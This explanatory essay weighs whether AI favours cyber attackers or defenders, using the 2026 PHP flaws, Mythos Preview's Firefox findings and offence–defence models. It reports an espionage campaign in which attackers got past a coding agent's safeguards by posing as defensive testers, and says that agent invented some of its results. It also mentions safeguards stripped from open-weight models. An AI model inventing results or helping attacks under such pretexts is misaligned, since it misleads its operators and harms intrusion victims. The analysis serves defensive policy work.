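# AI for cyber defence: whether it gives defenders the advantage, and who can be trusted with the strongest models

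## How software is attacked and defended, and where AI enters

AI for cyber defence uses artificial intelligence to protect computer systems by finding and repairing flaws in software and by detecting and removing intruders. Much of the recent work relies on general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, whose developers had ordinary commercial reasons to make them good at code. A model that can explain a security flaw well enough to repair it can often write the attack as well, so security specialists call the capability dual use. This raises the questions of whether such models help attackers or defenders more, and who should have the strongest ones, usually called frontier models. They could be available to the public, to a vetted group of defenders before anyone else, or to each organisation on its own machines.

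### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. CERT/CC is a centre that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities. Its guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, divides the handling of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation (usually a patch), public awareness, and deployment. The aim is to have a fix ready before attackers learn about the flaw.

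Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates, went through all six phases in 2026, though not smoothly. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security firm's field report, lists every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. Version 5.4.0 came out in 2012, so the faulty code had probably been on web servers for fourteen years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the first flaw. PHP limits the memory each web request can use. If a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-prepared and later use it as if it were complete, which corrupted memory. Under the right conditions, an attacker could exploit this to run code on the server without a password.

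Auditors had seen signs of this flaw in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code, every candidate fix threatened to break or slow other software, and the work stalled and restarted for months. With AI-assisted code review, a researcher at the security firm Calif found both flaws and reported them on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same ones in their own audits. Since four parties found the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model might well have found them too. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know of or hasn't yet fixed is called a zero-day, and users have no patch to install for it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first attacker its researchers had seen with a zero-day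 exploit that they believe AI helped to develop.

Security reports about PHP go to a small team of volunteers and paid contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written from inside the team, explains that someone has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. An agent (a model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, under little human direction) can help to write a report or draft a patch, but the team still wants a person to check the work.

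The patch took 71 days from the August report. During that time the people who knew kept the flaws secret under an embargo, while distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own customers, received the fix early so that they could ship it at the moment of disclosure. The embargo failed in several places. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation also accuses one distributor, Chainguard, of shipping the fix ahead of everyone else on the day of release, when attackers could study it and most users could not yet install it. (Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.)

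CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported an even earlier exploitation attempt, made against one of the company's decoy servers on 17 October, four days before disclosure and two days before rumours appeared on social media. Decoys provide good evidence that someone tried an attack, but only weak evidence that it would have worked. The PHP Foundation found no functional exploit among those circulating just before the release.

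AI makes such embargoes harder to keep. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a programmer's account of having only a rough idea of what an unpublished flaw concerned, which was enough for the programmer's AI agents to find the exploit.

The PHP project released the patched versions on 21 October, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates mass exploitation to shortly afterwards. A patch protects users only once they install it, and until then attackers can compare the code before and after to find the mistake it corrects. Specialists call a flaw that has a public patch but remains unpatched on some systems an n-day. Comparing the two versions used to take a skilled person's time. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, describes a framework that Google's researchers found on an attacker's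 server. It watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each one fixed, then drafted an exploit and launched it, all without a human. In another case in August 2026, one operator's agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, put the time from an empty workspace to the first real break-in at under four hours.

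Practical problems slow the installation of patches. Operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some companies and governments took their websites offline instead. The official patches covered only version 8.2 and later. OffSeq lists backported source code for three older branches, but researchers at Cisco Talos still estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from the October release's incomplete fix for the original pair.

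### From one server to the whole network

A flaw like PHP's gives an attacker the limited permissions of one web server process. Stealing customer records or extorting a ransom usually requires access beyond that process, which takes several more steps to gain.

An intrusion starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for exposed machines. The attacker then gains access, perhaps through an unpatched server, a default password or an email that tricks an employee. An AI agent can scan for machines, match what it finds against known flaws and try the exploits. A defender can have an agent run the same search on the company's own network, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* advises organisations to use AI to check their code before it goes live.

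Attackers next look for credentials, the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other machines. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account of a month in which nine government organisations used frontier models to examine their own public code, describes a project that ran an automated workflow whenever somebody posted a certain kind of comment. An outsider could put commands in the comment, which the workflow would run, and then collect the secrets stored in that environment and use them to tamper with the project. An AI agent can help an attacker search files for such secrets, or help a defender by finding the faulty workflow and proposing a repair.

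Once attackers have credentials, they move from machine to machine (lateral movement), then steal data, encrypt it for ransom or destroy it. The defender's tasks are to detect the attack, respond to it and recover. An agent can read logs and alerts to spot an odd login, then cut off an infected machine or cancel a stolen password. Acting quickly helps, but a wrong decision can shut down a working service, so organisations have to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised. Recovery depends heavily on backups. An agent can help rebuild systems from them and check the result, but it cannot restore data that was not backed up.

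AI agents can now carry an attack through every stage. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used a commercial coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and sorting stolen data. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that only a few of roughly thirty attempted intrusions succeeded, and that the agent invented some results, so the operators had to check its output by hand. By July 2026, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, could complete a simulated corporate intrusion in six or seven attempts out of ten.

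*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, groups the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The most concrete evidence is for code review, from a British exercise that produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees. One team passed each project through six agents in turn, each reading and challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member still checked every line and dealt with false alarms. The organisations repaired all the critical weaknesses, but they had already known about and contained some of the 407 problems, so the total overstates what the models added.

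### What the offence–defence balance measures

The question of which side gains is usually framed in terms of the offence–defence balance, a term from military studies that compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises how Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to software. When both sides spend little, extra money tends to help the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender missed. When both spend a lot, it tends to help the defender, because a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws and a thorough enough search could find them all. But real systems keep changing, and patches can introduce new flaws. PHP's users learned in November that a patch had done so.

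Well before the current models existed, Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argued against the view that cyberspace as a whole favours one side. Her 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is fighting and over what, so she holds that the balance exists only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

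Her test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She estimates that it likely cost the attackers more than the defenders and set the programme back by less than three months. Breaking into computers was comparatively easy, and the expensive part was learning how the plant controlled pressure in its centrifuges, which engineers knew but computers generally did not store. She also thinks much of what looks like an attacker's advantage comes from poor management by defenders.

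The PHP flaws illustrate her point fairly well. An attacker has only a short time to exploit them at a hosting company that updates its servers within hours, but the same exploit may work for years against a school with an unsupported version. Murphy and Stone describe organisations like the school as trailing-edge, meaning that they have old systems and few security staff, and are slow to adopt new defences. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

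Slayton found that skilled labour, more than technology, dominated the costs on both sides, and AI changes the cost of that labour. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of about £65 for a model's full attempt at a simulated company intrusion. Both attackers and defenders can use this cheap labour, so its price alone does not determine who benefits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders.

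### Who can see, monitor and cut off a model's use

Who benefits also depends on who can get the models, and on what terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs in order to run. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and users send requests to a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. In practice an organisation has three ways to use a model:

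| Way of using the model | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off the use |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model | The developer, the cloud company, or a government that gives them orders |
| Restricted-access programme | Usually the same companies | The same parties; the developer also chooses who may join |
| The organisation's own hardware | The organisation | The organisation; outsiders have no remote switch unless the software or licence gives them one |

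A public AI service comes with safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, and monitoring that lets the provider close accounts. These catch some misuse, but the provider sees only what a user asks for and has to guess why. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told the model they were doing defensive security testing, and genuine testers send much the same requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that overly cautious filters, which block security questions, also hamper defenders. Restricted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, try to avoid this problem by vetting users, who then receive a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot have.

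Users have to trust the provider in turn. The code an organisation sends for review is sensitive because it may contain unfixed flaws. The British exercise began with code that was already public, partly because departments could share it with little extra review. Users can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to them without warning.

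On-premises deployment means running a model on hardware that the organisation controls. It removes most of this dependence, but the organisation then has to secure and maintain the model itself. The model is usually open-weight, though a developer can also license a closed one to run on a customer's machines. An open-weight model can also be used through a cloud service, but the user's requests then still go to the company that runs it.

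Attackers can download published weights too. Bengio and colleagues note that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it offline, where no provider can monitor its use. They add that the developer cannot recall the copies. A restricted-access programme for a closed model can therefore give defenders a head start until attackers get an equally capable model through an open-weight release, a public service or theft.

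## The case that AI favours attackers

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". The NCSC was building its own AI defence system at the time. Chismon's argument is about the difference between attacking and defending, so it would hold even if both sides ran the same model at the same price.

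The NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with a saying from the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. A machine can check whether an exploit runs or whether malware "calls home" to its operator. An AI agent does well with this kind of feedback because it can try something, read the result and try again without asking anyone. Defence often provides no such feedback. If a company tightens its settings and a quiet month follows, the settings may have kept an intruder out, or there may have been no intruder.

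Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can usually try again after a failed attack, whereas a defender works on live systems that the business needs. A bad patch can take down the VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff reach the company network, and a badly written firewall rule can block a business function. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits the defender's AI agent to the speed of that person.

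Chismon's argument is convincing for work on running systems, but less so for work on code. A developer who wants to know whether a patch closes a hole can run the exploit against a copy of the program, before and after patching, and then run the program's ordinary tests. That gives an agent nearly as clear a signal as an attacker gets, and a mistake breaks only the copy. The signal can still mislead, as PHP's incomplete October fix showed. Attackers' signals also become less clear once they are inside a network, which explains the invented results in the 2025 espionage campaign. But a patch that works on the copy must eventually go onto the live machine, where Chismon's argument applies in full.

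### Which defensive jobs an agent can do alone

Chismon doesn't tell defenders to avoid agents. His post gives five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He suggests starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence (reports on attackers and their methods) for human analysts. Changing a firewall rule, which decides what traffic may pass in or out of a network, is one of his examples of an action that can go badly wrong. With the factors read in their ordinary senses, the two jobs compare roughly as follows:

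| Factor | Summarising threat reports | Changing a firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much the action touches | A document that a few analysts read | All traffic that matches the rule, perhaps across the whole network |
| Impact: what a mistake does | An analyst overlooks or misreads a threat | Staff or customers lose a service, or an opening stays exposed |
| Criticality: how much depends on the system | Little; the business runs without the summary | A great deal, if the rule sits in front of payments or patient records |
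| Predictability: how well anyone can foresee the result | The model may omit or invent details, but analysts can check the original | Poor where nobody has recorded which services use the connection |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Easy; the original report is still there | Easy to restore the old rule, if someone notices and can still reach the firewall; the lost hours don't come back |

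Context matters as much as the type of job. An agent that blocks one outside address for an hour, on a server no customer uses, scores low on nearly every factor, but the same agent scores high on most of them if it rewrites the firewall rule protecting a hospital's records. An organisation therefore has to sort actions one at a time rather than approve "AI for firewalls" as a whole, and this takes expert attention that trailing-edge organisations lack.

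Joint government guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends agents for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. It also warns that someone may misuse or take over an agent. An agent with permission to change firewall rules would be a valuable target for an intruder.

All five factors concern the harm an automated action might do, but waiting for approval can also do harm. Ezra and Zhang's attacker broke in within four hours, so a company that approves changes the next morning would have been too late. As attacks get faster, automating a firewall change may become worthwhile even if none of its five ratings has improved.

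The NCSC thinks attackers will soon run attacks autonomously from start to finish, which would leave defenders fewer chances to detect and respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Futurescot reports that the agency is developing a national system in response, called Cyber Shield, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its "red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and its "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time, across government networks and critical national infrastructure.

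Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisages these agents working without necessarily needing a human, according to Computer Weekly. That is hard to reconcile with Chismon's view that a human must answer for each action, unless the agents keep to low-risk work or researchers find a way to make riskier actions safe. Chismon calls making riskier actions safe an unsolved problem, and in September the NCSC was still preparing to publish a research agenda on it. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" rather than wait for agentic defence.

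### One opening is enough, and other asymmetries

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) make a broader case, predicting that AI will benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term. They study AI's marginal risks, meaning the threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond what attackers could already do. They graded AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. In early 2025, they found that most AI attacks on software systems existed only in research settings, and they found no work on using AI to deploy fixes. Their prediction therefore rests mostly on structural differences between the two sides.

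Guo and colleagues start with dual-use capabilities, which they call equivalence classes. For example, an attacker could use a patch-installing agent to install malware. They then turn to asymmetries between attackers and defenders to determine which side gains more, because dual use shows only that both sides gain.

An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against every threat. An attacker can also rerun an unreliable tool until it works, but when a defender's detector is unreliable, false alarms interrupt legitimate work and misses let intruders through. Even a good fix takes a long time to deploy, because staff have to test it, resolve conflicts with other software, roll it out and check it again. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Attackers who target thousands or millions of machines at once can accept a tool that fails on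 most of them, but a hospital needs its tools to work on its own machines, and needs those machines to keep running.

Guo and colleagues add an economic argument. Attackers strike when they expect to earn more than they spend, and defenders buy protection when it saves more than it costs. If AI makes attacks cheaper, more frequent and harder to spot, defence gets more expensive. Some poorer defenders then give up certain protections, which makes attacking them even more profitable.

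The claim that an attacker needs only one opening is weaker than it sounds, because getting in is an early stage of an intrusion. Suppose an attacker needs ten more steps to reach the customer records, and the defender has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each step. The attacker would get through unnoticed about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). So inside the network, the attacker is the one who must avoid every mistake. Specialists call this layering of obstacles defence in depth.

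AI weakens this reply. An attacker who can easily run the same attempt against 1,000 companies would still expect to succeed at about 107 of them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker finishes. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defence in depth breaks down against adaptive attackers working at large scale (op-ed summarised in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025). However, Zorz's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that attackers who use agent frameworks trade stealth for speed. That should make each step easier to catch, at least for an organisation that is watching and can respond quickly.

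Failed attacks can hurt attackers too. An attacker who tries a zero-day on the wrong machine, such as Amazon's decoy server, may reveal it to defenders. A spy agency could lose an expensive secret exploit this way, while a criminal reusing public exploits has almost nothing to lose. An article in Lawfare argues on related grounds that AI will change state attacks on large, wealthy organisations least, partly because bigger networks produce more data, which tends to improve models. The article also warns that as such attacks get harder, states may gamble on a single dramatic strike, with a higher risk of unintended escalation.

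Guo and colleagues also suggest that, because an AI model's output is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, so defenders would fix one set while attackers exploited another. If a program has ten equally findable flaws and each side independently finds a share *x* of them, the attacker will have, on average, 10*x*(1 − *x*) flaws that the defender missed. This is 2.1 flaws when both sides find 30%, 2.5 when both find half, and 0.9 when both find 90%, so the problem is worst while the tools are mediocre. In practice, searches may overlap more than this, since four parties found the same two PHP flaws. However, the calculation treats a flaw as gone once the defender finds it, and a hospital that takes 471 days to deploy a fix remains exposed throughout.

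All of this is argument rather than measurement, an objection Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) raise in *Cybersecurity AI*. In their own contest between AI agents, neither side had a significant advantage once defenders had to keep services running.

Guo and colleagues also limit their claim to the short term. They expect defenders to benefit later from early access to new models, from patches that AI writes and checks, and from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. New flaws would then be scarce and expensive to find, though they don't say when. Caleb Withers, in a report for the think tank CNAS (2025), argues that AI has historically helped defenders and that the danger will come when agents can carry out whole operations without the planning time that human teams need. Agents have since taken attacks through every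 stage, so that condition has been at least partly met.

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a policy brief, examines how different levels of AI progress would strengthen, weaken or alter the arguments Lohn collected on each side, and reaches no single verdict. He expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending, and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws, but it may also help people design less vulnerable software. Other arguments on the attackers' side have little to do with AI, such as the shortage of security staff and the limited budgets of small organisations, including many providers of critical infrastructure.

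### Organisations that have never invested much in defence

Murphy and Stone build their argument on those shortages. They point out that heavy spending on both sides helps the defender in theory, but that this result is useful only if defenders spend more as the threat grows. Google probably will, but many trailing-edge organisations won't, and an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing, whatever the technology. For these organisations, Murphy and Stone think the useful question is how much extra risk AI brings.

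Spending little on security has made some sense. The British survey that found slow patching also found that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and only 19% had trained staff in security within the past year. Most businesses without these protections escaped harm because vulnerable companies far outnumbered the skilled people with time to attack them. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, and the police caught some of the others. After a year without an attack, managers had no reason to raise the security budget.

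AI changes this calculation even if the company stays the same. Suppose a break-in costs £5,000 in skilled labour and has a one-in-twenty chance of earning £40,000. The expected return is £2,000, so a rational criminal leaves the company alone. If an agent cuts the cost to £500, the same company becomes worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost in this way and to let people with little technical knowledge launch attacks. They also think it will make attackers harder to identify, because investigators rely on reused code, working hours and other habits that an agent may not share with its operator.

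They also expect attacks to come sooner after each patch. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch. Attackers can scan most of the internet for one type of server in minutes, and AI can help them work out which servers run a vulnerable version. Catching up with today's best practice may therefore not make a slow organisation fast enough.

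Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff started patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. By then the attackers had stolen records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone grant that an AI system that kept an inventory of the company's software would probably have found the forgotten application. But an audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, and Equifax had not carried out the recommendations. A company that ignored its auditors seems unlikely to have acted on an AI system's advice.

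For the same reason, Murphy and Stone expect that writing patches faster will help these organisations only a little, since many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. They do expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in monitoring, because a company controls its own network and can in principle watch all of it. But every company's network is different, so adapting monitoring tools takes money and staff. Companies that wait for a wave of attacks before they invest will all compete for the same scarce specialists.

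The argument is largely sound, though some parts are weaker than others. A break-in that costs little doesn't guarantee a profit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, yet its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. An attacker's income can therefore greatly understate the harm. The claim about anonymity fits attackers who run their own models better than those who use a commercial service, where the provider can see the requests. Anthropic, for example, exposed the 2025 espionage campaign from activity on its own service. Small organisations can also avoid part of the problem by renting software from a cloud provider that patches it for them.

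In August 2025, Murphy and Stone forecast a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future. More than a year later, Martin reported record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. The forecast also depends on attackers having capable models that will do what they ask, which Murphy and Stone assume without much discussion. By November 2026, some attackers had such models. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted by Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, describes agent-driven attacks that ran on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers.

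## The case that AI favours defenders

Defenders have several advantages over attackers, and cheap AI labour could make all of them more useful. A software maker has all of its own code and can search it for flaws before release, when attackers have no copy to study. An organisation can watch its own network, whereas an intruder has to work out the layout from inside. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, points out that patching a flaw denies it to attackers for good, and that defenders who share their findings can split the work of searching.

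These advantages counted for less when finding flaws depended on scarce experts. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, explains that automated tools found some flaws easily, but others came to light only when an expert read through the code. An attacker could spend months of expert work to find a single flaw, while Mozilla had to find them all. A model that reads code as well as an expert makes both kinds of flaw easy to find, which reduces the attacker's advantage.

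An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla fixed in one release in April 2026. Techzine reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, and that Firefox's security fixes rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 that April. Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it saw. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

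AI developers hope that AI will give defenders a lasting advantage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's restricted-access programme, describes the programme as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published two months later, the company hoped for a permanent one. OpenAI likewise wants democratic societies to turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. Both companies sell these models and were describing their aims, so their statements are weak evidence that defenders will gain a lasting advantage.

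In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) expect defenders to gain more in the long run, mainly by fixing flaws before new code ships. They think attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release models like Mythos Preview carelessly. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) shares Mozilla's optimism, provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

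### The precedent of fuzzing

Carlini and colleagues base their long-run expectation partly on the history of fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. When fuzzers first ran at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But fuzzers such as AFL later became standard defensive tools. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, now runs them continuously on more than 1,300 open-source projects and has helped find thousands of bugs, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

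Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzing tool AFL, thinks a browser maker can run any flaw-finding tool that an attacker can, so it can respond to a glut of zero-days by searching harder. In *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he says he would bet that automated tools already account for 80 or 90% of the flaws that browser makers find and fix.

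The precedent is encouraging, but fuzzing never brought the number of flaws close to zero. GitHub reports that projects can spend years in OSS-Fuzz and still contain serious vulnerabilities. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, and an ordinary frame has a handful. Random changes to ordinary videos would almost never produce such a frame, but a reader of the code can notice that a counter could outgrow the space reserved for it.

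AI models also differ from fuzzers in a way that favours attackers. A fuzzer produces crashes, and turning a crash into a working attack used to require an expert. Mythos Preview can do both. In one test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, it wrote working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Fuzzing gave unskilled attackers much less help, so its history may understate how much they can gain before defenders catch up.

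### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) derives the same sequence from a simple model. An attacker and a defender both search a program that contains *N* flaws. If only the attacker finds a flaw, the attacker can use it as a zero-day. If both find it, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing.

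Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds each one with probability *p* while the defender independently finds it with probability *q*. On average, the attacker then knows of *Np*(1 − *q*) flaws that the defender has missed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools, so that *p* = *q*. The average number of flaws known only to the attacker is 9 (100 × 0.1 × 0.9) when each side finds 10%, 25 when each finds 50%, and 9 again when each finds 90%.

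At first both sides find so few flaws that they rarely find the same one, and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and the number of flaws known only to the attacker falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to a wall along a border. An invader can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half of one.

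This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. In missile defence, each interceptor has some chance of missing, and interceptors surrounding a ship would get in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many get through. Software defenders can hope to do better only if they can cover nearly all of the code.

Firefox gives a rough idea of how many flaws defenders were still missing in a well-defended program in early 2026. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes before Mythos Preview found its 271 flaws. If the two searches covered the same code, the earlier model had found less than a tenth of the combined total. At that level of coverage, better tools for both sides would help attackers. Mozilla avoided this by getting the stronger model before the public did. But to support Mozilla's claim that defenders can now find every flaw, a later,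 stronger model will need to search the same code and find almost nothing.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Garfinkel and Dafoe state three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are independent, nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left. The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which amounts to assuming instant patches. The worked example adds equal tools. Changing these assumptions one at a time, still with 100 flaws at the start, gives the following numbers of flaws that an attacker can use:

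| Situation | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds 50% | Attacker finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tools, independent searches, instant patches | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| The two searches overlap (a correlation of 0.5) | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| The defender finds only half as large a share as the attacker | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| A machine that installs no patches, while attackers learn from every patch | 19 | 75 | 99 |
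| Four times as much code, with as many flaws per line | 36 | 100 | 36 |

Searching for flaws helps defenders more when attackers would find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best study of rediscovery available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively. But they also suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. The overlapping audits of PHP in 2026 are one sign of this, and another is that Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of their model a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

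Defenders can lose their long-run advantage altogether if attackers have better tools. If the defender never finds more than half the share of flaws that the attacker finds, the attacker's stock of flaws the defender has missed keeps growing as the tools improve. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC holds that AI can ultimately benefit security, but that defenders' success depends on adopting it at least as fast as attackers do. If the defender instead finds 90% of 100 flaws while the attacker finds 50%, the attacker is left with only 5, which is the basic reason for giving defenders a head start.

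The assumption that patches are installed instantly matters most for organisations that are slow to update. On a machine that never installs a fix, the defender's discoveries do harm, because each published patch shows attackers another flaw that still works there. If software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 90% of them, the attacker can use 99 on that machine, the 90 it found and 9 more that the patches revealed. A software maker could therefore count itself ahead of attackers while some of its customers became steadily easier to attack.

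Even where organisations do patch, a delay can matter more than it does in the simple model. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how the number of attackers exploiting a flaw grows while the flaw stays open. Suppose this number doubles every week and defenders close half of the remaining flaws every week. The expected number of attacks is then the same each week, so the total keeps growing. In the model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open unusually long can push the average up without limit.

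AI may also find flaws more easily than it fixes them. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In the worked example, an attacker who also finds 77% would have about 18 usable flaws if defenders fixed everything they found, but 30 if they fixed only 61% of all the flaws.

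### When AI writes the new code

The supply of flaws is finite only for a program that nobody changes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) instead models flaws as a queue, with new ones arriving while defenders clear them and attackers exploit them. If AI makes all three happen four times as fast, the average backlog in such a queue stays the same, because the same events happen sooner. When only the arrivals and attacks sped up in the model, the expected backlog grew substantially.

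AI coding assistants could add to the number of new flaws. The last row of the table assumes that they help developers write four times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before. Even when both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker then has 36 to use, more than in the worst case for the original program. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that these assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. In April 2026 Schneier wrote that programs made quickly with AI were generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models had learned from a lot of insecure code and many of the people using them didn't understand security. Mozilla adds that AI-written programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could then multiply at least as fast as models find them.

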